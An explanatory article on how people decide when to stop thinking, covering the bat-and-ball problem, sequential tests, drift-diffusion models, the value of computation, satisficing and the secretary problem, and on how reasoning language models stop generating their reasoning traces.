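# How people know when to stop thinking, and what this means for AI reasoning

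## What does it mean to know when to stop thinking?

Knowing when to stop thinking means judging, partway through a problem, whether more thought is likely to improve the answer, and acting on that judgement. Psychologists study this ability as part of metacognition, which is people's monitoring and control of their own thinking. Computer scientists now face a similar question, because some language models write out long reasoning before they answer and often keep writing after the answer has stopped changing.

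The same arithmetic problem appears in research on human thinking and on AI reasoning. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Suppose three people are working on the bat-and-ball problem. Ana subtracts $1.00 from $1.10, gets 10 cents, writes that down and moves on. Ben also thinks of 10 cents, but he checks it and finds that the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. That is too much, so he uses algebra. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1, so x + (x + 1) = 1.10 and x = 0.05. He checks that a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat differ by a dollar and add up to $1.10, then writes down 5 cents. Clara does the same work as Ben, but instead of writing down her answer, she adds the prices again, redoes the algebra, wonders whether "costs $1 more" could mean something else, and adds the prices a third time. Her answer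 is as good as Ben's but took her several times as long.

Many people give the same answer as Ana. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made the problem the first item of a three-question test and gave it to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. Most of the wrong answers were 10 cents, and even people who got the problem right had often thought of 10 cents first. Frederick found "10 cents" crossed out next to "5 cents" in the margins, but never the reverse. *Slower is not always better*, a 2017 response-time study, found that correct answers also take longer than the 10-cent answer. But not everyone who reaches 5 cents goes through Ben's two steps. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd puts the rate of correct answers without reflection at 20% to 80% in his think-aloud research, with the bat and ball problem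 at the high end. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens.

### Signal, criterion and action

Ana, Ben and Clara each made a stopping decision, and any such decision has three parts. The signal is whatever the person monitors to judge how the thinking is going, such as how sure they feel, whether a check succeeded, or how long it has been since they found anything new. The criterion is the level the signal must reach before thinking stops. The action is what the person does next, which may be to answer, give up, switch approach or put the problem aside for later.

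Distinguishing the signal from the criterion is useful because a problem with either can produce the same behaviour. Ana may have felt completely sure of 10 cents, in which case her signal misled her. Or she may have felt half sure and not much cared, in which case her criterion was low. Telling her to be more careful could help in the second case but would do little in the first. Similarly, Clara's doubts may not have faded when the checks came out right, or she may have felt 95% sure and wanted 100%.

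Frederick's data suggest that Ana's problem is the signal. He asked people to estimate how many others would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who had answered 10 cents guessed 92%, and those who had answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Both guesses were far too high, but someone who thinks a problem is too easy to get wrong has no reason to keep working on it.

The criterion can also shift by itself, and some of the better evidence for this comes from memory research. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) describes studies in which marijuana increased the number of wrong answers people gave on recall tests but not the number of right ones. Nelson and Narens interpret this as a change in the threshold for offering an answer, not in memory for the answers. Mountaineers at high altitude on Everest gave fewer wrong answers, again with no change in correct recall. More ordinary factors, such as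 the size of the reward for being right, also shift the criterion. People may also set it low on purpose, as when they satisfice by taking the first option that meets a preset standard.

*Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) links what people do next to how confident they are. Confident people act on their answer. Unsure people hesitate, gather more information or change strategy, and people who feel unable to do the task look for help or give up.

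### Two levels of thinking

Most of this work builds on a framework that Nelson and Narens set out in the same 1990 chapter. They split cognition into two levels. The object level carries out the task, such as subtracting, solving an equation or searching memory. The meta-level holds a model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. Control can start, continue or end an action, but it provides no information about the object level, so a system with only control could never detect whether the task was finished.

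Ben's subtraction and his test of the 10-cent answer both belong to the object level. His suspicion that the answer came too easily is monitoring, and his decision to test it is control.

Ackerman and Thompson compare the meta-level to a thermostat, which registers the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. A thermostat beside a hot stove can shut off the furnace in a cold house even when it is working perfectly. Similarly, the meta-level acts on its model of the thinking, which may be wrong. Nelson and Narens accept this and treat introspection as an imperfect instrument whose distortions need measuring, but they point out that people still use it to guide their thinking.

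People can badly misjudge how well they have learned something. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio in which students studied each item for as long as they liked, with instructions to continue until they were sure of getting it 100% right on a later test. They then recalled 49%. The students had a very strict criterion for stopping, but they overestimated how much they had learned. However, each item got only one study session, and Nelson and Narens say that the role of motivation still needed exploring.

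### Confidence and calibration

The signal researchers study most is confidence, the estimated probability that the current answer is correct. Researchers can ask a person or a language model for this number. For a model, they can also compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words.

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, 90% of the answers they are 90% confident in are correct, as are 60% of the answers they are 60% confident in, and so on. If fewer are correct, the person is overconfident.

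Calibration is different from resolution, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Suppose a person reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one. Their calibration is very poor, because they are 95% confident in answers that are always wrong, but their resolution is perfect. If they stopped at 90% confidence, they would accept every wrong answer, but if they stopped at 97%, they would accept only right ones. Changing the threshold can therefore make up for poor calibration if resolution is good, but if resolution is poor, no threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

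Problems like the bat and ball seem to damage both. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, gave 59 students at Heidelberg Frederick's three problems and ten general-knowledge questions, and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 9 after each. On average, the students thought they had solved 2.41 of the three problems but had solved 1.86. On general knowledge they slightly underestimated themselves. They were about as confident in their wrong answers to the trick problems as in their right answers to the knowledge questions. A second study repeated this last result, but in two further studies people were somewhat less sure of their wrong answers to tricky problems than of their right answers to plain ones. In all four studies people were more confident when they had solved a tricky problem than when they had missed it, but the gap was smaller than for plain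 questions. So Ana's feeling of certainty probably carried some information, but not enough to hold her back.

### How a reasoning model stops

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer.

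In a trace for the bat-and-ball problem, a model might restate the prices, try 10 cents, calculate that the total would then be $1.20, set up the equation and get 5 cents. The model then generates a special token, the end-of-thinking marker, which closes the trace, and writes the answer for the user.

An ordinary reasoning model has no separate component that decides when to stop thinking. It stops when it generates an end-of-thinking marker, which is one of the tokens in its vocabulary. At every step, the model can generate this marker or any other token, including words like "Wait" that start another round of checking. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) writes p(t) for the probability of the marker at step t, so the trace continues with probability 1 − p(t). If p(t) stayed at one in a thousand, about 37% of traces would still be running after 1,000 tokens. In practice, p(t) rises and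 falls depending on what the model has just written.

The model learns those probabilities in training. When it trains on example traces, the penalty for predicting a token z that continues the trace splits into two terms:

−log π(z) = −log(1 − p(t)) − log q(z)

Here π(z) is the probability the model assigns to z, and q(z) is the probability of z given that the trace does not stop. The first term trains the model to continue, and the second trains it to choose the right token when it does. A long example therefore trains the model a little to continue at every token before the end marker, and to stop only at the marker.

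If stopping is a learned prediction, developers can retrain it, as Brown and colleagues did. They cut recorded traces from a small model at up to 40 points each, prompted the model for an answer at every cut, and looked for the point after which the answer no longer changed. Then they trained the model to make the marker likely from that point on and unlikely before it. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the average length fell from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. They didn't train on the first correct answer because a model can reach it and then abandon it. In one trace, the model found the correct angle for a pie chart, 107 degrees, then changed it to 106, and later returned to 107.

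Here the marker's probability combines signal, criterion and action, with chance serving as the criterion. Methods that interrupt a model from outside separate the three again. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as having four parts: a schedule for checking the model, a measurement such as confidence or agreement between trial answers, a rule that turns the measurement into a decision, and an intervention, usually inserting the end-of-thinking marker. Apart from the schedule, these parts match the psychologists' signal, criterion and action. However, the action is less dependable than it is in a person, because a model may continue deriving and correcting in its final answer after the forced marker.

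Whether a model "knows" when to stop depends on how strictly we define the word. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, answer yes. Their search extended several candidate traces in parallel and kept those with the highest average probability per token under the model. On 100 mathematics problems, it reached 92% accuracy with about 2,200 tokens of thinking, against 84% and about 3,100 for ordinary sampling. In the traces it kept, the marker tended to rank first by that average as soon as it appeared, even though its probability as the next token could still be low. This is a weaker kind of knowing than Ben's, because it relies on comparing several traces, which isn't possible when the model produces only one. But the results do suggest that the model's probabilities contain information about when to stop, which could serve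 for monitoring in Nelson and Narens's terms, and that ordinary sampling does not use this information for control.

### Stopping too late and stopping too early

A longer trace costs more money and keeps the user waiting longer, because each token takes computation and the model generates tokens one after another. Huang and colleagues show a trace in which the model had the right answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452 before it stopped. This is common. In *Concise-9B* (2026), half of all traces had settled on their final answer within the first 36% of the thinking.

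The effect on accuracy is harder to determine. A model gets hard problems wrong if it stops too soon, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one if it continues too long. Huang and colleagues cite a finding by Shrivastava and others on a 2025 mathematics contest. Among problems that drew both right and wrong answers, the longer response was more likely to be the wrong one in 72% of cases. This doesn't prove that the extra length caused the errors, since a model may also write more because it is already failing to solve the problem.

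The model DeepSeek-R1 made Clara's error of stopping too late when it was asked "1+1=?". *Not All Thoughts are Generated Equal* (2025) reprints the trace, in which the model gets 2 by adding apples, then considers whether the user might mean binary numbers and counts on imaginary fingers before it stops.

Ana stopped thinking too early, and software can make the same error on the same problem. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) presents a search method that explores several lines of reasoning until a predictor gives one a high score. The subtraction that leads to 10 cents reads smoothly and may score well. If it does, the method commits to it and may never explore the line that leads to 5 cents.

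The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that both write disproportionately long traces on simple problems and reason too little on complex ones. Telling such a model to think less on every problem would help it on the simple ones but hurt it on the complex ones.

People who give a wrong answer have not always stopped thinking too early. In experiments by Frederick and Andrew Meyer, which the economics blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) summarises, many people failed the problem even after being told that 10 cents was wrong. Frederick had believed in 2005 that catching this error was practically the same as solving the problem. A warning that many people miss the problem raised the share of correct answers from 13% to 23%, and telling people that 10 cents was wrong raised it by 16 to 23 percentage points. Meyer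 and Frederick call those who correct themselves after this second hint "careless" and the rest "hopeless". Only the careless stopped too early in any useful sense, because the hopeless had little to gain from more of the same thinking.

Checking is also a weak safeguard when the checker is attached to the answer. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* describes another of their experiments, in which some people were shown a bat at $100 and a ball at $10. Almost none of them thought the prices differed by $100, but three-quarters of the people who had come up with those prices themselves went on to defend that claim. Asking someone in that position to check again is unlikely to help. They would do better to switch approach, for instance by writing out the equation Ben used.

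## When would an ideal thinker stop?

An ideal thinker, in the mathematical sense, follows the stopping rule that best balances accuracy against time or effort. Statisticians found such a rule in the 1940s for people who gather evidence. Computer scientists later extended the idea to a thinker who gathers no new evidence and can only think further.

### Waiting until the odds are high enough

Suppose Ben is looking for the station in a strange town and comes to a junction. The station is either left or right, and he has no idea which. Each passer-by points the correct way 70% of the time, independently of the others. How many people should he ask?

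Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave a rule for problems of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test. After each clue, Ben updates the odds that the station is on the left:

new odds = old odds × P(clue if left) / P(clue if right)

Ben stops as soon as the odds for either side reach a bound. The bound depends on how often he is willing to be wrong, which Wald's other 1945 article, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, leaves to the investigator. If Ben accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction, the bound is 0.95/0.05, or odds of 19 to 1.

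Each person who says "left" multiplies the odds for left by 0.7/0.3, about 2.33, and each person who says "right" divides them by the same number. If Ben hears left, right, left, left, left, left, his odds go from 1 to 2.3, back to 1, then to 2.3, 5.4, 12.7 and 29.6, and he stops after the sixth answer. A net lead of three gives only 12.7 to 1, so he needs a lead of four. Opposite answers cancel, so 14 answers to 10 are as convincing as 4 to 0. Because the lead moves in whole steps, Ben overshoots the bound a little, and his actual error rate is 3.3%.

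This rule takes 9.3 people on average. If Ben had fixed the number in advance and gone with the majority, he would have needed 19 people for the same error rate. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average. British codebreakers developed a similar framework during the Second World War, and Gold and Shadlen later applied it to simple perceptual decisions.

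The proof assumes that the clues are independent and that Ben knows how reliable they are. If all the passers-by had learned the way from the same wrong map, Ben would learn little more from four answers than from one. Clara's repeated additions in the bat-and-ball problem have this weakness, because she may well make the same slip again.

### From odds to response times

Psychologists use a continuous version of Wald's test to explain how long people take over simple decisions. In the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, Ben's lead becomes a position x that changes continuously. It drifts towards the correct answer at an average speed μ while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person answers when x reaches an upper bound, B, or a lower bound, −B.

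Much of the evidence comes from a task in which people watch a cloud of moving dots and judge whether it is drifting left or right. Experimenters make the task harder by letting fewer of the dots move together, which lowers μ. If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the model gives:

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^(−2Bμ))

average decision time = (B/μ) × tanh(Bμ) seconds

With B = 1, answers to an easy display (μ = 1.5) are 95% correct and take 0.6 seconds on average, while answers to a hard one (μ = 0.5) are 73% correct and take 0.9 seconds. Doubling the bound to B = 2 raises accuracy on the hard display to 88% but lengthens the average decision to 3 seconds. These averages exclude the time a person needs to see the display and make the response. *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) estimates that time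 at 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for most of its participants.

So a single criterion, B, controls both speed and accuracy. *Of monkeys and men* (Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues, 2015) reports that models of this type have accounted for data from a vast range of perceptual tasks for almost 40 years, nearly always with a bound that stays constant during the decision.

Wald's test in its pure form matches people less well. It predicts that right and wrong answers take equally long, and *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) lists this among several predictions that people's behaviour contradicts. Wrong answers took longer than right ones in Kira and colleagues' dot task, but the wrong answer comes faster on the bat-and-ball problem. A steady drift towards the truth describes that problem poorly, because the first evidence to arrive favours the wrong answer, 10 cents.

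### Should the bound fall over time?

Now suppose Ben doesn't know whether the passers-by are any use. There is a 50% chance that he is in a town where each passer-by is right 70% of the time, and a 50% chance that everyone is a tourist and guesses. After 20 answers, he has 10 for each side. A tie is much more likely if everyone is a tourist, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the answers contain any information falls from 50% to 15%. Another answer would take Ben as long to get as before but would probably teach him less, so he may do better to pick a side and start walking.

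Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues, in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making* (2012), worked out the ideal rule for this situation. Let g be the current confidence that the answer is "left", and let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The value of being at confidence g at time t is

V(g, t) = max{ g, 1 − g, E[V(g′, t + δt)] − c(t) × δt }

The three options are answering "left", answering "right", and watching for a further moment δt, which changes the confidence to some g′ and costs c(t) per second. The researchers solved the equation backwards from a time so late that the person must already have answered. The ideal thinker stops whenever answering "left" or "right" has a higher value than watching longer.

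If every display is equally hard and the penalty per second is constant, Wald's flat bound is optimal. If difficulty varies and the person can't tell in advance how hard a display is, the bound falls towards 50%, even when the penalty per second is constant. It falls faster if the displays are harder on average, if the penalty per second rises, or if a quick answer brings the next chance of a reward sooner.

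Kira and colleagues tested this by penalizing slow responses. Four people gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for each error, and were told to earn as many points per minute as they could. Halfway through, the researchers began cancelling trials that ran past a deadline, without telling the participants. The deadline would have cancelled about 10% of trials if participants had kept their earlier pace. Instead, their response times fell by 34% on displays with no overall motion but by only 9% on the clearest ones. The estimated bounds fell during each trial in both halves of the experiment, and more steeply in the second half. Participants earned about 99% of the points they would have earned with the ideal bounds.

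In *Revisiting the evidence of collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making*, however, Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues (2015) found more support overall for fixed bounds than for falling ones, using data from humans and other primates across three kinds of task. Boehm and colleagues add that falling bounds were more likely after extensive practice or when the experimenters delayed feedback. They also note that a decision-maker may earn only slightly more with falling bounds than with well-chosen fixed ones.

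These results can both be right. Kira's four participants trained until their earnings levelled off and could see their points per minute throughout. People without that practice and feedback have little chance to discover that a falling bound helps, and little to lose if they don't. Palestro, Weichart and colleagues (2018), in *Some task demands induce collapsing bounds*, also found that whether the bound falls depends on the task. An explicit deadline seems to be one demand that makes it fall. Thura and colleagues found that people accept lower confidence as a deadline approaches, which *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* describes as equivalent to a falling bound. Ackerman's diminishing criterion model makes a similar claim about problems that take much longer than quick judgments about dots.

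### The value of one more step

Wald's test takes the acceptable error rate as given. Whether Ben should accept 5%, 1% or 20% depends on how much he gains from a right answer and what he gives up to ask each question. Asking takes effort, and it can also mean missing an opportunity. *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* gives the example of someone choosing lunch from a menu, who may miss the passing waiter again.

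Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea of pricing thought in this way to work by Matheson and by I. J. Good in 1968. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for an agent that takes the cost of deliberation into account in the best possible way. Russell and Wefald developed the idea in 1991 as the value of computation. For a single step of thinking it is

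value of computation = expected quality of the best answer after the step − expected quality of the best answer now − cost of the step

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, each check takes effort worth 0.02, and Ben's answer has a 0.80 chance of being right. If one check would raise that chance to 0.83, the value of computation is 0.83 − 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.01, so the check is worth making. If a second check would raise it only to 0.84, its value is 0.84 − 0.83 − 0.02 = −0.01, so he should stop after the first.

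A step can improve the answer only if it might change the answer. If a check makes Ben feel surer but could not change what he writes down, its expected improvement is zero, so by this formula it isn't worth the effort.

The same prices work at the junction. If finding the station is worth 1 and each question costs a fixed amount, every possible lead has a net value, which is the chance of being right minus the average cost of asking:

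| Lead required | Chance of being right | People asked on average | Net value at 0.02 each | Net value at 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 20.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Ben should wait for a lead of three at 0.02 per question and a lead of four at 0.01. So a 5% error limit suits him at 0.01 but is too strict at 0.02. If Ana trusts the first person she meets and Clara waits for a lead of eight, Clara does worse than Ana at 0.02, even though Clara is almost never wrong.

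### Where looking one step ahead fails

The one-step formula can make a thinker stop too early. Suppose Ben has asked one person, who said left, so he is 70% sure that left is correct. If the next person agrees, he still goes left, and if they disagree, he has a tie and can only guess. Neither answer would give him a reason to prefer right, so his expected accuracy stays at exactly 70%. The one-step value of the second question is therefore −0.02, and a thinker who looks only one step ahead stops there.

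But it is worth asking two more questions together. If Ben follows the majority of three people, he is right 78.4% of the time. This raises his chance of being right by 0.084, at a cost of at most 0.04. The second question is valuable only as a step towards the third. Proofs and long calculations are often like this, since half of one may not change the answer at all.

Hay and colleagues prove that looking only one step ahead can make a thinker stop too early but never too late, because continuing is ideal whenever the one-step rule calls for it. They also prove that stopping is ideal if the one-step rule calls for stopping now and in every state that further thinking could lead to.

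The full definition of the value of computation avoids the problem by including later steps. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a step as the improvement from taking it and continuing optimally, minus the penalty for the whole optimal sequence. When no step has a positive value, the thinker stops and acts on its current belief. Researchers formalize this by treating thinking as a series of choices, called a metalevel Markov decision process. Its states are the thinker's beliefs, and its choices are the available computations plus the option to stop. Each computation carries a penalty, and the reward arrives only when the thinker stops and acts.

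An ideal thinker will sometimes spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose Ben knows the 70% figure for certain, pays 0.02 per question, and has a tie after 26 people. He has spent 0.52, which is more than the 0.50 he would have gained at the start by learning the answer for certain. But that money is gone, and the tie puts him back where he started, so if asking was worthwhile then, it still is. Hay and colleagues give a similar example in which the ideal thinker could in principle go on for any length of time. They also prove that the average number of steps cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost per step, so very long runs are rare. In Ben's case, the average cannot exceed 0.50/0.02, or 25.

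It matters that Ben knows how reliable the clues are. Hay and colleagues also consider a choice between an option of known value and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each trial of the uncertain option shifts the estimated success rate less than the last, and they prove that the ideal thinker never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 trials, where c is the cost of each trial. If c is 0.02, the ideal thinker runs at most nine trials.

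Despite its flaw, the one-step formula can work well in practice. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used it to choose which lines of play a program for the board game Othello should examine. They show that the formula's assumption does not hold in general, but their program soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method at the time, while examining far fewer positions. Both programs judged positions in the same way.

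### Algorithms that can stop at any time

All of this assumes that the thinker has an answer ready whenever it stops. Many algorithms don't, because they produce nothing until they finish, but anytime algorithms do. *A Validated Ontology for Metareasoning in Intelligent Systems* (Caro, Cox and Toscano-Miranda, 2022) defines them as algorithms that can return a valid solution even if someone interrupts them, and whose solutions gradually improve with more time.

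A performance profile shows how good the solutions of such an algorithm are after different amounts of time. Suppose that on past problems an algorithm reached a quality of 0.70 after one minute, 0.80 after two, 0.83 after three and 0.84 after four. If we subtract 0.02 for each minute, the net values are 0.68, 0.76, 0.77 and 0.76, so it is best to run the algorithm for three minutes. Using the whole profile also helps avoid stopping too early, which can happen when looking only one minute ahead. An algorithm that gains nothing in its third minute but 0.10 in its fourth would still be worth running for four.

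Profiles also help a system choose between algorithms. Caro and colleagues describe a shipping company with three algorithms that plan routes to three cities. If the company has only a third of the usual time, the system compares how well each algorithm tends to do in that time and runs the one with the best expected result. This may not be the algorithm that does best with unlimited time.

But a profile is an average over past problems, so it can't show that the current problem is already solved. To detect that, the system has to monitor its current solution. More thinking also doesn't always improve the answer. If someone had interrupted Brown and colleagues' pie-chart trace just after the model dropped the correct angle, the answer would have been worse than if they had interrupted it slightly earlier.

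### Thinking about whether to think

Working out the value of a check takes time and effort, just as the check itself does. If an ideal thinker must first decide whether that effort is worthwhile, that decision needs justifying too, and so on without end. Philosophers and psychologists call this the regress problem.

Even one level up, finding the ideal rule can take a lot of work. Filling in the table of leads took far more work than asking six people for directions. Hay and colleagues show that when the choice is between a known option and an uncertain one, the work of computing the ideal rule can grow with the square of 1/c, where c is the penalty for each trial. If c becomes ten times smaller, the computation can take a hundred times as much work.

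Russell and Wefald responded by stopping at one level and using a one-step formula, so that the estimate takes little computation. Satisficing is another solution, since a person with a preset standard never has to estimate what further search would bring.

Lieder and Griffiths answer the regress differently in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They define a resource-rational strategy as the one, out of all the strategies a given mind could run, with the highest expected reward after subtracting a penalty for the thinking it requires. This is an average over the situations that the mind usually faces. A person can follow such a strategy without reasoning about which one is best, because evolution or years of practice may have already produced it. For example, a driver can brake at the right distance without solving equations.

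*Learning to select computations* applies the same idea to software. A program practises on many problems and learns to estimate the value of a computation from quantities that are quick to calculate, so the slow part is done before the program is given the real problem. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) turns strategies that a computer has found into simple rules that people can follow.

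In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Callaway and colleagues looked for this kind of efficiency in how people plan. Participants planned routes on a screen where the reward at each point stayed hidden until they clicked on it, so each click stood for one step of thinking ahead. The researchers computed the ideal strategy for the task and compared it with simple ones, such as always exploring the most promising route first. Simple strategies came close to ideal in some environments but not in others. People adapted their planning to the environment in a way that broadly matched the ideal strategy and that no single simple strategy could explain. They also departed systematically from the ideal, which the researchers suggest may be due to mental limits that their model left out.

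This answers the regress for familiar problems. But a learned rule is less reliable the less the present problem resembles past ones. Ana's habit of accepting an answer that comes easily probably works for most sums of this size, but it fails on the bat-and-ball problem because that problem is unusual.

### Can this theory fail a test?

That explanation of Ana's mistake is suspiciously easy to give, because researchers can make almost any behaviour look ideal if they are free to decide what a person values, how large a penalty thinking carries and which strategies are available. Trusting the first passer-by is a poor strategy if the penalty is 0.02 per question, but the best one available if it is 0.10. An observer who knows only that Ana asked one person can always justify the higher penalty by supposing that she finds talking to strangers unpleasant.

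Drugowitsch and colleagues, for example, worked backwards from the bounds that best explained the behaviour of two monkeys and six people, and calculated what cost of time would make those bounds ideal. This cost stayed roughly constant at first and then rose. The result is informative if the participants behaved ideally, but it can't show that they did. Boehm and colleagues also point out that the people in the study received the same pay however well they did. Drugowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that assuming different penalties for errors did not change their overall conclusions.

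The theory is easier to test when it predicts something that researchers did not use to fit it. Drugowitsch and colleagues' model implies that any growing urgency to respond should be the same for easy and hard displays, since the person doesn't know which kind they are watching. Recordings from monkeys' brains matched this prediction. Experimenters can also set how much people lose by continuing, as Callaway and colleagues did with clicks and Kira and colleagues did with deadlines, and predict how behaviour should change.

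Earning close to the maximum is not strong evidence that someone follows the ideal rule, because noticeably different rules can earn nearly as much. At 0.02 per question, Ben gets within about 3% of the best possible result whether he stops at a lead of two, three or four. Kira and colleagues' participants all earned about 99% of the maximum, yet the shapes of their bounds differed. Better evidence is that they lowered their bounds when they faced deadlines. After the deadlines were removed, three of the four slowed down again, though not to their original pace.

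## Do people settle for good enough?

People often settle for good enough, but their idea of good enough changes as they search. In experiments where options arrive one at a time, people tend to accept the first one that meets some minimum standard, and most lower that standard as the options run out. Researchers can calculate the best standard to use in these experiments. People commonly set theirs too low at the start, and in some tasks they keep it too high near the end.

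### A standard in place of a comparison

The ideal thinker has to know how likely each outcome is and what further search would require. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people do such calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler procedure, which he was calling satisficing by 1956.

Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one by one, and the seller takes the first that exceeds $15,000, which Simon calls the aspiration level. The seller compares each offer with that number and never has to rank the offers against each other. One could object that $25,000 is better than $16,000, though both are satisfactory. Simon answers that the seller may never have both offers at once, and that if several arrive on the same day, the seller takes the highest.

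Stopping at a good enough option can shorten a search enormously. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate, for example, doesn't look for another. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a game can go about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

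The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A seller who gets no good offers lowers the asking price until an offer meets it, so the search usually ends. The seller could also keep the price and look for buyers in another town. Simon suggests that the more persistent someone is, the more they widen the search instead of lowering the standard.

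In an appendix, Simon shows that the best acceptance price on any day is the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and choosing well from then on. Calculating it means working backwards from the last day, using the probability of every offer on every remaining day. A seller without that information can start with a high acceptance price, watch what people offer and adjust. In his second paper on the subject, in *Psychological Review* (1956), Simon asks how simple a choice mechanism can be and still produce the main features of adaptive behaviour. He concludes that organisms satisfice and do not, in general, optimise.

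### Good enough options and good enough answers

Simon's seller can see that $16,000 is more than $15,000, but Ana, who wrote down 10 cents for the bat-and-ball problem, can only judge how sure she is of her answer. When people satisfice in their thinking, their confidence in an answer has to reach the standard. In the diminishing criterion model, which Ackerman and colleagues reviewed in 2020, that standard falls as people keep thinking. The model also includes a limit on how long they are willing to think (Ackerman and Morsanyi, 2023).

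People can satisfice over options without satisficing over how much they think about each one, and vice versa. Suppose Ben is looking for a flat. He might take the first one that meets his requirements, but read the lease three times before deciding that it does. Or he might compare all twenty flats on the market, but glance at each for only five seconds.

The risks differ too. Ben may miss a better flat if he takes the first adequate one, but if he stops thinking as soon as he feels sure, he may choose a flat that isn't adequate.

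### Stopping at one good reason

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein turned satisficing into take-the-best, an exact rule for choosing between two options. Goldstein's thesis, *Models of Bounded Rationality for Inference*, calls the general approach one-reason decision making.

Suppose Ben has to say which of two towns, Ashby or Barton, has more inhabitants. He has heard of both and can look up three cues: whether each town has an airport, a university and a top-division football team. A cue's validity is how often the town that has the feature is the larger one, when only one of the two has it. Say the validities are 90% for the airport, 75% for the university and 70% for the team. Ben checks the most valid cue first, but both towns have an airport, so he moves on to the university. Only Ashby has one, so he answers Ashby without looking up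 the football teams.

This stopping rule doesn't require a set level of confidence. Ben stops at 90% confidence if the airport decides the question and at 75% if the university does, whereas Wald's test would continue until the odds reached the same bound in either case.

If we assume the cues are independent, we can work out how much accuracy he gives up by ignoring the remaining ones. Suppose Ashby has the only airport, but Barton has the only university and the only team. The airport favours Ashby by 9 to 1, and the other two cues together favour Barton by 3 × 2.33, or 7 to 1. Ashby is still ahead, so looking up the other two cues could not have changed the answer. But if the airport's validity were only 80%, it would favour Ashby by just 4 to 1, and the other two would outweigh it. In that case, when all three cues distinguish the towns, take-the-best is right 80% of the time and weighing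 all three is right 84.5% of the time.

Ignoring the other cues loses little accuracy when the first cue is much better than the rest, or when the cues overlap, for instance if the towns with a university are nearly always the ones with a team. Weighing every cue also requires estimating every weight, which is error-prone with only a few examples to learn from. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on the populations of German cities, where it matched or beat multiple regression, a standard way of weighting all the cues.

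### Stopping too early in the secretary problem

To find out how well people's standards work, researchers need a task with a known best rule. The most famous such task is the secretary problem. Ben interviews a known number of applicants in random order. After each interview, he knows only how that applicant ranks against the earlier ones, and he must hire or reject them on the spot. He wins only if he hires the best applicant of all.

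The best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% of applicants, then hire the next one who beats everyone so far. To see where this comes from, suppose Ben rejects the first k of n applicants whatever they are like. If the best applicant comes later, in position i, Ben reaches them only if the best of the i − 1 people before them was among the k he rejected. The chance of that is k/(i − 1). Averaging over all positions gives:

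chance of winning = (k/n) × [1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)]

With ten applicants, someone who rejects the first three and then takes the next one who is better than all of them has a 39.9% chance of picking the best applicant. The chance is 36.6% if they reject the first two and 28.3% if they reject only the first. As the number of applicants grows, the best share to reject at the start approaches 1/e, about 37%, and so does the chance of picking the best applicant.

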